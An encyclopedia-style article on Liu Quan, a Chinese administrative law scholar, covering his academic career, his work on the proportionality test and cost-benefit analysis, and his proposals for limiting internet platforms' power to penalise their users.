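# Liu Quan, administrative law scholar at the Central University of Finance and Economics

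## Education, university posts and public roles

Liu Quan (刘权) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law who teaches at the law school of the Central University of Finance and Economics (CUFE) in Beijing. He became known for his work on proportionality, the test of whether a state measure goes too far. Since 2016 he has also written about the sharing economy, internet platforms and the regulation of new kinds of business. His name is common in China, but his articles list his CUFE affiliation.

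### Administrative law and administrative discretion

Administrative law governs what public authorities may do, what procedures they must follow, and how courts review their actions. It covers the licence a restaurant needs before it opens and the lawsuit the owner can bring if an inspector fines it. Public authorities include more than ministries and city bureaus. In *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制* ("The Legal Regulation of Internet Platforms' Power to Penalise", 2025), Liu gives the examples of lawyers' associations, which manage lawyers under the Lawyers Law, and universities, which grant degrees under the Degree Law. Statutes authorise both to carry out public tasks, so people who object to their decisions can sue them in administrative cases.

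Administrative discretion is the room that legislatures deliberately leave an authority to choose whether and how to act. Liu (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* ("The Rule-of-Law Logic of Inclusive and Prudential Regulation in the Digital Economy"), argues that clear rules fixed in advance cope badly with changing circumstances, so statutes increasingly use open wording. His examples are a clause of the Administrative Penalty Law that lets authorities forgive a first offence, and the Personal Information Protection Law's heavy use of the word "necessary", which leaves officials to decide what is necessary.

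In the same article, Liu discusses the case of Chen Chao, who carried passengers in Jinan through a ride-hailing app. The city's passenger transport office treated this as running a taxi without a licence, fined him 20,000 yuan and confiscated his earnings. On appeal, the Jinan Intermediate People's Court agreed that Chen had broken the rule but annulled the penalty, reasoning that when something new meets a social need, an assessment of its harm should take account of public feeling as well as existing regulations. Whether Chen had a licence was a question of law, but the severity of the penalty was a matter of discretion, and Liu considers a severe penalty disproportionate for conduct that did little harm.

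Most uses of official discretion never reach a court. In *比例原则在行政实践中的适用* ("Applying Proportionality in Administrative Practice"), Wang Jing (2017) examines bans on internet cafés, limits on buying and driving cars, and campaigns against "Chinese-style road crossing", in which crowds cross regardless of the lights. Wang, who taught at the national academy for government officials, considers officials' self-restraint more important than judicial review. Xiao (2023) gives some reason to agree with her, arguing in *State-centric Proportionality Analysis in Chinese Administrative Litigation* that Chinese courts hearing administrative cases tend to uphold state and collective interests.

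### How legal scholars influence lawmaking

Chinese law professors have several routes to the people who write the rules, the most direct being a seat in the legislature. Zhou Guangquan, a professor at Tsinghua University, is an example. In March 2023, the *院长专栏* ("Dean's Column") of Tsinghua's law school described him as a vice-chair of the national legislature's Constitution and Law Committee who had been deeply involved in national lawmaking for 15 consecutive years.

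Far more scholars advise from outside. Chen Weidong of Renmin University took part in the 1996, 2012, 2018 and 2026 revisions of the Criminal Procedure Law, according to Wang Lina (2026), in *“禁止有罪推定”拟入法，有何影响？* ("What Would a Statutory Ban on the Presumption of Guilt Change?"), an interview in the magazine *Caijing*. During the 2012 round he raised four problems with the authorities: torture to extract confessions, obstacles to defence lawyers, witnesses who do not appear in court, and high rates of detention. That year's revision introduced a rule excluding confessions that investigators had obtained by torture, and a review of whether an arrested suspect still needs to be in custody. Most witnesses still do not appear in court, which Chen now calls the hardest problem. The new statute clearly overlaps with his advice, but that does not show how much influence he had.

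Regulators get more regular advice from standing expert groups and commissioned research. European Law Institute's *Bingwan Xiong* lists a Renmin University specialist in digital law who serves on expert groups for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and for Beijing's municipal government. Liu's colleagues did similar work, according to CUFE Law School's *PROFESSORS* (2018). Du Ying, who works on intellectual property, had research funding from the central office for cyberspace affairs for a project on protecting intellectual property online, and from the national intellectual property office for one on rebuilding the trademark system. Deng Jianpeng, a specialist in financial technology, had joined legislative seminars and consultations at the national financial regulators many times.

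In August 2026, the legal scholar Fan Chongyi argued in an essay on the news site Caixin, *涉案财产问题应为刑诉法修改重中之重* (2026) ("Property in Criminal Cases Should Be the Top Priority of the Revision"), that the coming revision of the Criminal Procedure Law should protect property as seriously as personal liberty. The draft that reached the legislature in November included changes to the procedures for seizing, freezing and disposing of property, but the timing alone doesn't show that the essay influenced them.

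Other essays visibly fail. The finance commentator Liu Feng (刘锋, a different person) published eight suggestions on the draft Financial Law in April 2026. When the second draft appeared in November, he compared the two versions line by line in Caixin's *职能边界与利益冲突治理* (2026) ("Functional Boundaries and the Governance of Conflicts of Interest"). He found several useful improvements, but no response to two of his most basic points, which were where financial administration ends and supervision begins, and how the law should handle conflicts of interest. So he made both points again before public comment closed on 5 December.

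Journal articles take effect more slowly than any of this, but their influence may be deeper. Scholars first brought proportionality into China from German law through law journals. Officials and courts then began to use it, and the Standing Committee of the national legislature eventually adopted it as a criterion for reviewing lower-ranking rules. Wang Xu (2024) examines that adoption in *论比例原则在备案审查中的展开* ("Proportionality in the Review of Filed Legislation").

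### Education and academic career

Liu studied law at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, where he earned a bachelor's degree in 2006 and a master's in 2009. He was a visiting scholar at the University of Hamburg in 2012–2013. He received a doctorate in constitutional and administrative law from Peking University in 2014 and started teaching at the Central University of Finance and Economics (CUFE) that July. These dates come from his English faculty profile, CUFE Law School's *LIU Quan* (2016).

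The profile does not include the title of his dissertation or the name of his supervisor. The dissertation may have been about proportionality, but this is a guess based on his other work from those years and his year in Hamburg, since the doctrine comes from Germany. In 2012 he published a Chinese translation of an English article on proportionality and "the culture of justification". In 2014 he published a translation from German on the protection of fundamental rights in Europe, with proportionality as the worked example, and two articles of his own on proportionality, one of them in *China Legal Science*.

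Liu was probably promoted from lecturer to associate professor between April 2017 and 29 September 2018. He was a lecturer at the earlier date, according to the author note in Liu (2017), *均衡性原则的具体化* ("Making the Balancing Principle Concrete"), an article in *The Jurist* on the last step of the proportionality test. By the later date he was on the staff list in CUFE Law School's *ASSOCIATE PROFESSORS* (2018). His individual profile is dated 10 January 2016 and already gives his rank as associate professor. But it also lists an article from 2018, so the school must have revised the text after posting the page, and the profile is best read as a description of him in about 2018.

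He was still an associate professor when his article on the digital economy came out in 2022. His 2025 article lists him as a "Longma Scholar" distinguished professor (特聘教授) of CUFE. The university had already included him in its first group of young Longma (龙马, "dragon horse") Scholars by 2018. A distinguished professorship is a named appointment and does not necessarily come with promotion to the ordinary rank of full professor. In 2017 he was also chosen for the first intake of a Beijing scheme to train "100 law talents".

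In his first years at CUFE, Liu taught conventional public law subjects to undergraduates and postgraduates, covering administrative law, administrative litigation, comparative administrative law, and remedies for people harmed by official decisions.

### Posts in technology law and public roles

In about 2018, Liu headed the law school's department of artificial intelligence and cyber law and was executive director of its research centre for the digital economy and the rule of law. He was also an editor at *Law and Economy* (财经法学), a law journal that CUFE founded in 2014, the year he arrived.

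The first of these titles is only a rough guide to his research. None of the eleven papers that CUFE Law School chose as representative of his work has artificial intelligence in its title, and only one, a 2016 article on the sharing economy, is clearly about internet business. The rest are mostly on proportionality and the ordinary workings of government, including one on auditing social assistance. The department gave him responsibility for a field before he had published much in it. His major article on platforms, *网络平台的公共性及其实现* ("The Public Nature of Internet Platforms and Its Realisation"), did not appear until 2020.

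Liu's colleague Huang Zhen, a professor of financial law, wrote in 2017 and 2018 about the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test products under relaxed rules. Liu wrote about it in a 2022 article, where he also cited Deng Jianpeng's 2018 paper on initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by issuing digital tokens. The article came from a project on the legal side of the business environment for the digital economy, funded by the Beijing Social Science Fund.

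Outside the university, CUFE Law School lists him as "director" in seven learned societies. This probably translates *lishi* (理事), a member of a society's council, since one person is unlikely to run seven societies at once. Two of them deal with internet law, the China Cyber and Information Law Society and its Beijing counterpart. The other five cover administrative law, administrative enforcement, consumer protection, real estate and "soft law", meaning rules that guide conduct without state compulsion, similar to those a platform writes for its users.

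As of about 2018, Liu's public roles were advisory. He was a consulting expert on litigation services for the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, and belonged to the Ministry of Education's pool of experts for its national network for teaching young people about the law. He had led research projects for the education, justice and civil affairs ministries and for the China Law Society, the official national body for legal scholars. He had also published more than 30 journal papers and more than 20 articles in *People's Daily*, *Guangming Daily* and other media.

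Liu had therefore used every route to lawmakers that his colleagues used, except a seat in the legislature. The profile lists no statute he helped to draft and no judicial document he advised on, and it gives only the title of his consulting role at the Supreme People's Court. Being on an expert list made influence possible, but the evidence for these years shows little more than that.

### Main publications

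Titles are in English translation.

- 2014: "Legitimate Purpose and the Reconstruction of Proportionality", *China Legal Science*, no. 4
- 2015: "Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Regulatory Tool", *Administrative Law Review*, no. 1
- 2016: "On Making the Principle of Necessity Objective", *China Legal Science*, no. 5
- 2016: "The Cooperative Administration of the Sharing Economy", *Law and Economy*, no. 5
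- 2017: "Making the Balancing Principle Concrete", *The Jurist*, no. 2
- 2017: "Interdisciplinary Scrutiny and Reflection on Proportionality", *Law and Economy*, no. 5
- 2020: "The Public Nature of Internet Platforms and Its Realisation", *Chinese Journal of Law*, no. 2
- 2021: "Making Proportionality Precise, and the Limits of Doing So", *Studies in Law and Business*, no. 4
- 2022: *Proportionality* (比例原则), a book from Tsinghua University Press
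- 2022: "The Rule-of-Law Logic of Inclusive and Prudential Regulation in the Digital Economy", *Chinese Journal of Law*, no. 4
- 2023: "The Structure and Application of the Principle That Penalties Must Fit the Fault", *China Legal Science*, no. 2
- 2025: "The Legal Regulation of Internet Platforms' Power to Penalise", *Chinese Journal of Law*, no. 3

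## Proportionality as a test of government action

Five of the eleven papers that CUFE Law School lists as Liu's representative work are about proportionality (比例原则).

### The German test

Proportionality began as a limit on the police. Mei Yang (2020), then a lecturer at Wuhan University, gives its history in *比例原则的适用范围与限度* ("The Scope and Limits of Proportionality"). According to a German handbook of 1802, the police could act only when necessary. A Prussian court took up the idea in the Kreuzberg case of 1882. The Berlin police had limited building heights in part of the city in the name of public welfare, and by Mei's account the court held that the limit went further than necessary.

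The modern proportionality test dates from 1958, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Bavarian authorities' refusal to let a man open a pharmacy. The authorities thought the town's existing pharmacy was enough and feared that a second would endanger public health. The court found that they had exaggerated the danger. Yu Gaizhi (2023), a criminal law scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes in *比例原则刑法适用的限度* ("The Limits of Applying Proportionality in Criminal Law") that this was the first judgment to set out the usual three steps in detail.

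The first step is suitability, which requires the measure to help achieve its purpose, even if only partly. The second is necessity, which requires the authority to choose the measure that does the least harm to people's rights among those that would achieve the purpose. The last is balance, or proportionality in the narrow sense, which requires the harm to be in proportion to the public benefit.

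Ye Huicheng (2025), a legal philosopher at Fudan University, applies the steps to the pharmacy case in *比例原则的基本观念及其普遍化* ("The Basic Idea of Proportionality and Its Universalisation"). The ban on new pharmacies was suitable because it could have helped keep the supply of medicines orderly. It failed the necessity test because a second pharmacy would not inevitably cause disorder and the authorities had better ways to prevent it. Ye thinks the ban would also have failed the balancing test, since the man's freedom to practise his occupation outweighed an unlikely danger.

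### Adding a test of the purpose

None of the three steps examines the purpose of the government's action. That makes sense if the legislature chooses the goals and officials only look for ways to reach them. In 2014 Liu proposed adding a first step, in which a court asks whether the purpose is legitimate. According to Ye's summary, Liu argued that citizens' rights would lack effective protection without this step. Mei reports that Liu and the legal scholar Jiang Hongzhen also supported it because administrative agencies now make many rules of their own, and so set many of their own goals.

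In his 2022 article on the digital economy, Liu still held that many administrative decisions involve ranking competing social values. He described the traditional view as one in which agencies do purely technical work, finding the means to goals that legislators have set.

Mei thinks the proportionality test should not examine a measure's purpose. Whether an authority is serving the public interest is a question of legality, which other rules already cover, such as the rule that agencies may not contradict statutes. Proportionality applies after that question is settled, and concerns only how reasonably the authority chose its means. Mei also expects that a court that rejected the purpose at this new step would never examine the means, which is the part of the test that controls discretion. Judges who disliked a measure might also wrongly find fault with its purpose. Mei gives the example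 of a scholar who objected to the Chinese government's use of joint sanctions, in which several agencies penalise the same person, against people who breach social morality. The scholar called the purpose illegitimate, but Mei argues that the goal was to promote public morality and that the coercion was the real problem.

Mei's last piece of evidence comes from Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German constitutional court, who found that German judges accept practically any purpose the constitution does not forbid. Almost no law has failed because of its purpose.

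Grimm's finding weakens Mei's worry about crowding out, since a step that nearly every measure passes cannot end many cases early. When it does end one, little is lost, because if the authority's goal was improper, it doesn't matter whether it used the least restrictive means. The risk of confusing means with ends is more serious. To reduce the related risk of pretexts, Xie Libin suggests in *比例原则的适用范围与审查基准* ("Proportionality Review") that courts should be strict in identifying the authority's real purpose but should not demand too much of that purpose.

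Yang Dengfeng would also keep the purpose out of proportionality, but would put it under the principle of good faith. In *合理、诚信抑或比例原则* ("Reasonableness, Good Faith or Proportionality"), Yang argues that reasonableness and good faith already cover the purpose, so adding it to proportionality would place it under three principles at once. Yang also wants to keep abuse of power and obvious impropriety separate as grounds on which Chinese courts review decisions. Neither Mei nor Yang wants improper purposes to escape review, so the disagreement is mostly about where courts should examine purposes.

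Chinese legislation does not settle the matter. Wang Xu reproduces the national legislature's criteria for reviewing lower-ranking rules, which list exceeding one's authority and conflicting with a higher law separately from proportionality. This fits Mei's division between legality and reasonableness. But the proportionality item covers "the measures taken and their purpose", so Liu's reading is also possible.

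Scholars have not settled the question either. Zhai Yi and Jin Longjun (2024), in *比例原则目的正当性审查方法新论* ("A New Method for Reviewing the Legitimacy of Purposes"), blame the lack of a proper method for reviewing purposes. They propose valuing the interests a purpose would protect and those it would restrict, requiring the first value to be larger, and openly discussing whatever is hard to measure. This comes close to doing the balancing step twice. Ye treats the four-step version as established doctrine. Jiang Tao (2026), in *比例原则的刑法学再造* ("Rebuilding Proportionality for Criminal Law"), keeps three steps and considers the purpose under suitability.

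Mei is objecting to Liu, but names him only in the footnotes and responds to him and Jiang Hongzhen together. Liu's 2022 article still includes a step for assessing the purpose of the government action, and it does not cite Mei.

### Making necessity and balance more exact

The necessity step requires officials to work out which measures would achieve the purpose equally well, and then which of those does the least harm. Yu objects that "least harm" has no clear standard. Liu's 2016 article in *China Legal Science* was about making this step more objective.

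The necessity step, read strictly, rules out a measure only if a milder one would be equally effective. Suppose a safety rule produces benefits worth 100 and harm worth 50, while a milder rule produces benefits worth 99 and harm worth only 5. Most people would choose the milder rule, but the necessity step does not require it because it is slightly less effective. The harsher rule may also pass the balancing step, since its benefits are twice its harm.

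Liu examined the balancing step in his 2017 article in *The Jurist*. In his view, people applying it abused their discretion, did too little to measure the interests at stake, and reasoned backwards from the result they wanted. Other scholars had tried to remedy these faults by having the person doing the weighing use a mathematical formula, or by having the parties argue out the disputed facts.

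Liu wanted to combine the two points of view. Under his method, the decision-maker takes the least harmful measure left by the necessity step, uses cost-benefit analysis to estimate its effects, and calculates

ratio = public benefit promoted ÷ harm caused.

The decision-maker then applies a separate rule to judge whether that ratio is acceptable. The calculation therefore informs the judgment without replacing it.

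The measure with the highest ratio of benefit to harm may not have the highest net benefit, which economists usually try to maximise. A measure with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1 has a ratio of 10 and a net benefit of 9. One with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 50 has a ratio of only 2, but a net benefit of 50. The ratio is useful for checking whether a measure does too much harm for what it achieves, but it is a poor way to find the measure that does the most good overall.

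Liu wrote about the theory and practice of cost-benefit analysis in America in 2015, and returned to the subject in 2021 in "Making Proportionality Precise, and the Limits of Doing So". In 2022 he cited the 2021 article for the view that numbers should supplement the qualitative test, because they make options comparable and conclusions more objective. He accepted that such analysis cannot remove subjective judgment, and argued that officials should therefore do it in public and let anyone challenge the results.

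### The four-step version and the case of Chen Chao

Liu's 2022 article contains a complete version of the test, for which he cites his book *Proportionality*, published the same year. He presents it as a way for regulators to assess a proposed measure:

1. Set a reasonable purpose, taking account of economic development, public expectations and the cost of regulating.
2. Choose a measure that has a real link to that purpose.
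3. Among the options that would achieve the purpose equally well, choose the one that affects businesses least.
4. Use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether the harm is in proportion to the good.

The costs in the last step include public spending as well as the damage to businesses. If these costs are out of proportion to the public benefit, the regulator may not adopt the measure.

In 2014, Liu's first step was to have someone check whether a purpose was legitimate, but in this version the regulator chooses its own purpose. Mei's objection is weaker here, because an official designing a policy has to think about its purpose anyway, whatever lawyers call that step.

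The Jinan court annulled a 20,000 yuan fine against Chen Chao, a ride-hailing driver. Liu considers the fine disproportionate and explains briefly that it did not balance administrative goals against protecting a new kind of business, and did not help to meet the public's needs. Neither he nor the court went through the four steps, so the analysis below applies them to the fine as an illustration.

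The city's purpose is easy to defend if it was to keep passengers safe and the market orderly, but harder to defend if it was to protect licensed taxis from competition, especially as Liu believes ride-hailing helps break the taxi trade's monopoly. If the purpose was safety, a fine has a real link to it because it discourages unlicensed driving, although it does nothing to make a particular car or driver safer.

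On a strict reading, the 20,000 yuan fine could still pass the third step. A warning or a small fine would have burdened Chen less, but it might also have worked less well, because drivers who think inspectors will rarely catch them may treat a small fine as a business expense.

The penalty is hardest to justify at the last step. Its costs include the fine, the earnings that the city confiscated, and the discouragement of a service that people wanted. If Chen's driving did little harm, punishing him so heavily brought little benefit. The court reasoned similarly and gave weight to public feeling. But there is no obvious way to quantify public feeling, and a judge who thought unlicensed drivers were dangerous could follow the same four steps and uphold the fine, so the steps can show where judges disagree but can't resolve the disagreement.

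Chen's punishment also raises the question of blame. In 2023 Liu published an article on the principle that penalties must fit the fault. A year earlier he wrote that authorities should consider the circumstances, the offender's ill intent and the harm to society when they hold someone liable. Ill intent has no obvious place in the proportionality test. Mei makes a similar point about criminal law, where courts must consider whether offenders were responsible for their actions, though none of the three traditional steps requires this. The two principles can lead to different penalties, because a fine large enough to deter every unlicensed driver in a city may be much more than an individual driver deserves.

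### Cost-benefit analysis as a rival

Some scholars would rely much more on cost-benefit analysis than Liu does. Dai Xin and Zhang Yongjian argue in *比例原则还是成本收益分析* ("Proportionality or Cost-Benefit Analysis?", 2018) that proportionality is at best an incomplete form of it. Decision-makers who follow the steps mechanically can overlook relevant costs and benefits, as with the two safety rules above. Dai and Zhang accept that the test may help to limit the discretion of courts reviewing government measures, but they oppose its wide use for choosing policies, which is the purpose of Liu's 2022 version. On their view, the test would be easier to justify for reviewing Chen's fine than for designing the rules for ride-hailing.

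They criticise scholars who want to make proportionality a basic principle of "law's empire", but name none in the article's abstract. Liu may be one of these scholars, since Ye uses the same phrase and cites a 2017 article by Liu and Ying Liangliang for it.

The two later made their case in English, with Zhang writing as Yun-chien Chang. In *Cost-Benefit Reasoning Versus Proportionality*, a reply to critics, Dai and Chang (2021) noted that both sets of critics admitted proportionality had shortcomings but still rejected cost-benefit analysis as a replacement.

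Ye also rejects cost-benefit analysis, which measures every consideration on one scale to find the option with the greatest social welfare. A large enough gain for other people can therefore justify almost any loss to one person. Ye considers this a misunderstanding of rights, which concern what people are owed. If supporters answered by counting rights and justice as part of welfare, Ye argues, the method would include every kind of moral reason and would no longer be distinctive. Ye concedes that proportionality also allows weightier considerations to override rights.

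Ye directs this argument at Dai and Zhang, and cites Liu's 2021 article among the works that treat the two methods as separate. Yet Liu's 2017 article gave the balancing step two functions, to protect rights from excessive interference and to promote the welfare of society as a whole, and Ye's objection applies to the second. Liu has a partial defence because he leaves the calculation until the last step. A measure with an improper purpose, or one that does needless harm, fails before anyone adds up its benefits. Once a measure reaches that step, however, a large enough public benefit can still outweigh a serious loss to an individual.

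Ye does name Liu in the main text when criticising a different idea, that proportionality exists to limit public power. Ye attributes this idea to many scholars, including Liu and Mei, and believes that their means-and-ends reasoning turns either people's rights or the public interest into a mere tool. Ye would base the test on the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle that allows some actions with both good and bad results. Under this doctrine, a doctor may give a pregnant woman a treatment that saves her life and ends the pregnancy, because the doctor foresees the loss of the fetus but does not use it as a means. Similarly, an authority may pursue the public good and accept a proportionate loss of rights as a side effect, but may not use that loss to reach its goal.

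Ye's condition works badly for penalties. A fine deters people because it hurts, so the burden on the driver is the city's means of getting its result. Taken literally, the condition would rule out even the mildest deterrent fine, along with the 20,000 yuan one. Liu's simpler approach of comparing means and ends handles Chen's case better.

### How far the test reaches

Mei's other main objection is to the growing use of proportionality outside administrative law. The test protects only rights that the state may sometimes limit, so it does not apply where a right is absolute, as with the bans on slavery and torture. Mei also considers it unnecessary in criminal law, which already requires punishments to fit crimes, and in civil law, which deals with parties of equal legal standing and has its own rules against bad faith and the abuse of rights. Mei would not apply the test in wartime, when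 officials have no time to compare options, but would keep it for lesser emergencies such as the 2020 epidemic.

Mei wants to use the test more widely within administrative law. In Mei's view, officials giving out benefits should choose the option that best protects the recipient, within what the state can afford. Mei also cites Liu's 2019 study of administrative judgments to show that Chinese courts already apply the test to penalties, coercive measures and the taking of property.

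Yu quotes wording that matches Mei's section headings and replies that the problems caused by extending the test do not justify rejecting it altogether. She thinks it can guide those who write and interpret criminal law, but agrees that it should not become one of that field's basic principles. Zhang Lanlan (2022), in *比例原则的私法适用何以可能?* ("How Can Proportionality Apply in Private Law?"), disputes the assumption that proportionality belongs to public law because it came from there. Constitutional lawyers gave the principle its name after the Second World War, but Zhang finds the same idea in the original German Civil Code.

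Liu has also applied the test to private law. Anyone handling personal data must have a legitimate purpose and take no more than necessary, and Liu (2021), in *论个人信息处理的合法、正当、必要原则* ("On the Principles of Legality, Legitimacy and Necessity in Processing Personal Information"), treats this rule as an application of proportionality. Mei's argument assumes that private parties are roughly equal, but Liu thinks that the people who hand over their data and those who process it are increasingly unequal, and that asking for consent has become a formality.

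## The power of internet platforms over their users

Liu first wrote about internet business in 2016, in "The Cooperative Administration of the Sharing Economy". In the sharing economy, people hire out spare cars, rooms or time, usually through an app. Zhang Xiaoyu, who taught at the national academy for officials, describes the legal problem in *互联网分享经济对行政法规制的挑战与应对* ("The Sharing Economy's Challenge to Administrative Regulation"). Existing rules restricted how people could use property and who could enter a market or profession, which made much of the new business formally illegal. Zhang cites an estimate that about 50 million people in China provided such services in 2015.

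These were ordinary questions for a scholar of licences and fines, and Chen Chao's rides in Jinan also raised them. Liu's CUFE colleague Gao Qinwei (2017) discussed them in *分享经济的创新与政府规制的应对* ("Innovation in the Sharing Economy and the Government's Response") and thought self-regulation should be part of the answer. But a platform that regulates itself also regulates everyone who trades on it, and by 2020 Liu was writing about how platforms treat their users.

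### The argument of 2020

Liu's 2020 article is about e-commerce platforms where other businesses sell, such as Taobao. He thinks a company that sells only its own goods online differs little from an ordinary shop.

He begins by arguing that these platforms perform public functions. He thinks scholars who compare a platform to a market hall that rents out stalls, or to a neutral pipe that carries information, overlook how much it governs. A large platform may issue hundreds or even thousands of rules. Taobao enforces its rules with more than ten measures, from warnings and lower search rankings to closing a shop. Platforms also settle disputes, and users who dislike the result rarely sue, partly because they fear retaliation. Liu therefore says platforms have quasi-legislative, quasi-executive and quasi-judicial powers.

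His next premise is that platforms hold private power (私权力) over their users. He borrows Max Weber's definition of power as the chance of getting one's way in a social relationship despite resistance. Platform users accept the rules when they register, much as citizens in social contract theory give up some freedom to a government. Liu still considers the power private because users, unlike citizens, are not sovereign, the agreement is commercial, and many platforms have competitors.

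Liu considers this power useful. Without it, more sellers would fake their sales and reviews, and officials could not inspect millions of online shops on their own. But a platform also seeks profit. It may admit low-quality sellers to grow, or raise fees for sellers who cannot easily leave because they have spent years building a reputation there.

Existing law gave those sellers little protection. When Tmall declined to renew a company's shop in 2018, a court held that the renewal criteria were for the platform to decide and that judges should not assess whether they were reasonable. In an earlier case against Taobao, another court left it to users to judge whether the rules were reasonable. Competition law was also hard to use, because a seller had to prove that the platform dominated a market whose boundaries and shares kept changing.

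Liu concludes that platforms should meet basic standards of procedural and substantive justice, and that courts should enforce them. Procedural justice includes telling users about a decision against them, giving reasons and hearing their reply. Substantive justice includes proportionality, equal treatment and protection for users who reasonably relied on the existing rules. He would use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much of public law to apply to platforms, rather than applying all of it.

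Power alone can't support this conclusion. A large supermarket can also impose terms on a small supplier, but few people would expect it to hold a hearing before it drops a product. Liu's argument therefore also depends on the premise that platforms perform public functions. Platforms do so to very different degrees, and he sets no minimum size or market share for the standards to apply.

He also wants platforms to do more policing. Under the "safe harbour" rule, a platform that doesn't know about a violation is not liable if it acts once someone notifies it. Liu thinks this lets platforms feign ignorance, and he wants them to act as gatekeepers that prevent violations. He admits that this could overburden platforms, and that shifting the state's work onto them would increase the private power he wants to restrain.

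### What counts as a platform penalty

Liu's 2025 article concentrates on penalties. He defines a platform penalty (平台处罚) as a punitive measure that reduces the rights, or adds to the duties, of a user who has broken the platform's order. He sorts the measures he found in platform rules into five classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reprimands | Warnings, deducted points, downgrades |
| Financial penalties | Deductions from a deposit, less support in sales promotions |
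| Restrictions on conduct | Bans on listing goods, limits on a post's audience, bans on commenting |
| Loss of status | Exclusion from promotions, shop closures, account bans |
| Others | Lower search rankings, deleted sales records, removed followers |

Liu does not count measures that only stop harm as penalties, because they are not meant to punish. His examples include cutting a link, suspending a shop's business and freezing its deposit. Yet his list of financial penalties includes "restricting the release of a deposit". The seller cannot use the money in either case, so the difference depends on the platform's purpose, which outsiders can rarely check. A platform could therefore avoid Liu's limits on penalties by describing a punishment as a precaution.

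Platforms can misuse penalties against competitors, as two decisions by China's market regulator in 2021 show. The regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan for forcing merchants to "choose one of two", meaning to sell on its platform and not on a rival's. Alibaba had punished merchants who refused by lowering their search rankings and excluding them from promotions. The regulator also fined Meituan, a food delivery platform, 3.442 billion yuan for similar conduct. Meituan had built a data system that automatically detected which merchants had joined competing platforms.

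In 2024 hundreds of sellers protested against fines by Temu, the cross-border shopping platform. One seller said Temu named the fault, such as a missing item or bad packaging, but gave no evidence. Liu also worries about platform staff who take money to unblock accounts, and about platforms that ignore counterfeit goods because the sales bring them traffic.

### Where the power to penalise comes from

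Liu rejects the view of some scholars that the state authorises platforms to penalise users. He points out that users cannot bring administrative cases against platforms, whereas people can bring them against universities and other bodies that statutes authorise. He also rejects the view that agencies delegate the power to platforms, because the Administrative Penalty Law requires delegation to be in writing and makes the agency responsible for the results, while platforms act in their own names.

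This reasoning describes current procedure well but explains less convincingly where the power comes from. If platforms do exercise state power, the lack of administrative lawsuits against them might be a gap in the law.

Liu argues that platform penalties are not contract remedies, because they punish and deter, while contract remedies mainly compensate for loss. A platform also writes one set of rules for everyone, and can mute a user or remove followers, which are not normal remedies for breach. Zhou Xuefeng and Xiao Mengli hold the main rival view, that users agree to the rules, so a platform that penalises them is enforcing liability for breach of contract.

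Other scholars compare platform penalties to the discipline a club imposes on its members. Liu thinks the comparison is close, but platform users are not members of an organisation, and platform rules affect public order well beyond internal affairs.

Liu argues that platforms' power over users comes partly from the users, who cede some of their rights when they join, and partly from the state, which gives platforms legal duties that they can fulfil only by controlling users. For example, several statutes require platforms to take "necessary measures" against violations. Liu thinks these must sometimes include punishment, because removing a fake product does not deter the seller from listing another. He classes these penalties as sanctions under a new kind of social norm.

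The first source is doubtful by Liu's own standards, because later in the same article he says that consent to standard terms has become a formality, since users are locked in. Such consent can hardly justify a power to punish. The state's duties are a stronger basis, but they mostly concern illegal conduct and don't explain penalties for breaking a platform's purely commercial rules. Liu's proposal to involve users in writing the rules might partly fix the problem with consent, since it would give them something real to consent to.

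The choice of theory has practical effects, for example on the rule that a seller of fakes must pay ten times the sales. JD.com's version charges 1 million yuan or ten times the shop's total sales, whichever is higher, so a shop with total sales of 20,000 yuan would owe fifty times that amount. In ordinary contract law, a court may generally treat agreed damages as excessive if they are more than 30 per cent above the actual loss. Some courts have avoided that limit by reasoning that the money goes to consumers and that businesses can judge the amount for themselves. Liu would have courts examine whether the payment is proportionate. That would protect sellers better than no review, but a strict application of contract law might protect them more.

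### Limits on penalties

Liu would require platforms to match each penalty to the user's fault, taking account of intent, harm, duration and previous violations. He uses the principle of proportionality to make that judgment more exact. A platform should not punish if rewards or other milder methods would work, and should not ban an account permanently if a temporary ban would be enough. Even the mildest effective penalty can fail the balancing step. Liu gives the example of a permanent ban that bankrupts a company and puts many people out of work.

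Liu recommends trying reprimands first, then financial penalties, restrictions on conduct and finally loss of status. This order is only a rough guide to severity, since most small sellers would rather lose the right to list goods for a week than pay JD.com 1 million yuan. Some platforms already let users who broke a rule by mistake pass an exam or do charitable work instead of taking the penalty.

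Liu sets out six minimum due process requirements for platforms. They should publish their rules and how they apply them, and let users take part in making the rules. They should notify anyone they punish, listen to that person's defence, give reasons for serious penalties and provide a fair appeal. For the most severe measures, such as a permanent account ban, he would normally require a hearing, which could be simple or elaborate depending on what the user stands to lose.

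Liu is strictest about notice, which he thinks users cannot waive. By contrast, a Hangzhou court found nothing wrong with a games company permanently banning a player named Shen without warning, because the two sides had not agreed that the company must notify him first. But in 2023 a Shanghai court criticised a platform for restricting a merchant without saying what the merchant had done wrong or how long the restriction would last. Liu points out that notifying a user by text message costs almost nothing. He would still let platforms and users negotiate whether a warning must come before the formal decision.

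A 2021 case shows what closer court review can look like. A Shanghai information company had penalised a user named Bi for disturbing its platform's order. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held that penalties should be a last resort because they directly restrict users. It also found that the company had the burden of proof and had not shown that the "likes" in question had any real effect on the platform's order or seriously threatened it. The court therefore did not accept the penalty.

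Liu approves of this reasoning but rejects the court's view that the Cybersecurity Law and other legislation had authorised the company to manage its users. The court applied limits similar to his despite holding that view, which suggests that his limits do not depend on his theory of where platform power comes from.

Liu wants judges to check the evidence, then the choice of penalty and, if necessary, the rule itself. He thinks the review should be stricter when more is at stake for the user. Because Chinese judgments do not generally bind later courts, he also wants legislation to set the minimum requirements. He warns that applying all the controls on government to platforms would raise their costs and discourage innovation.

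### Personal data and automated decisions

In his 2021 article on personal information, Liu applies proportionality to data. He would allow the original purpose of processing to change, within the limits of what the person whose data it is could reasonably expect. He reads necessity as requiring processors both to use the least harmful means and to do enough to keep the data safe. The second duty goes beyond the usual necessity test.

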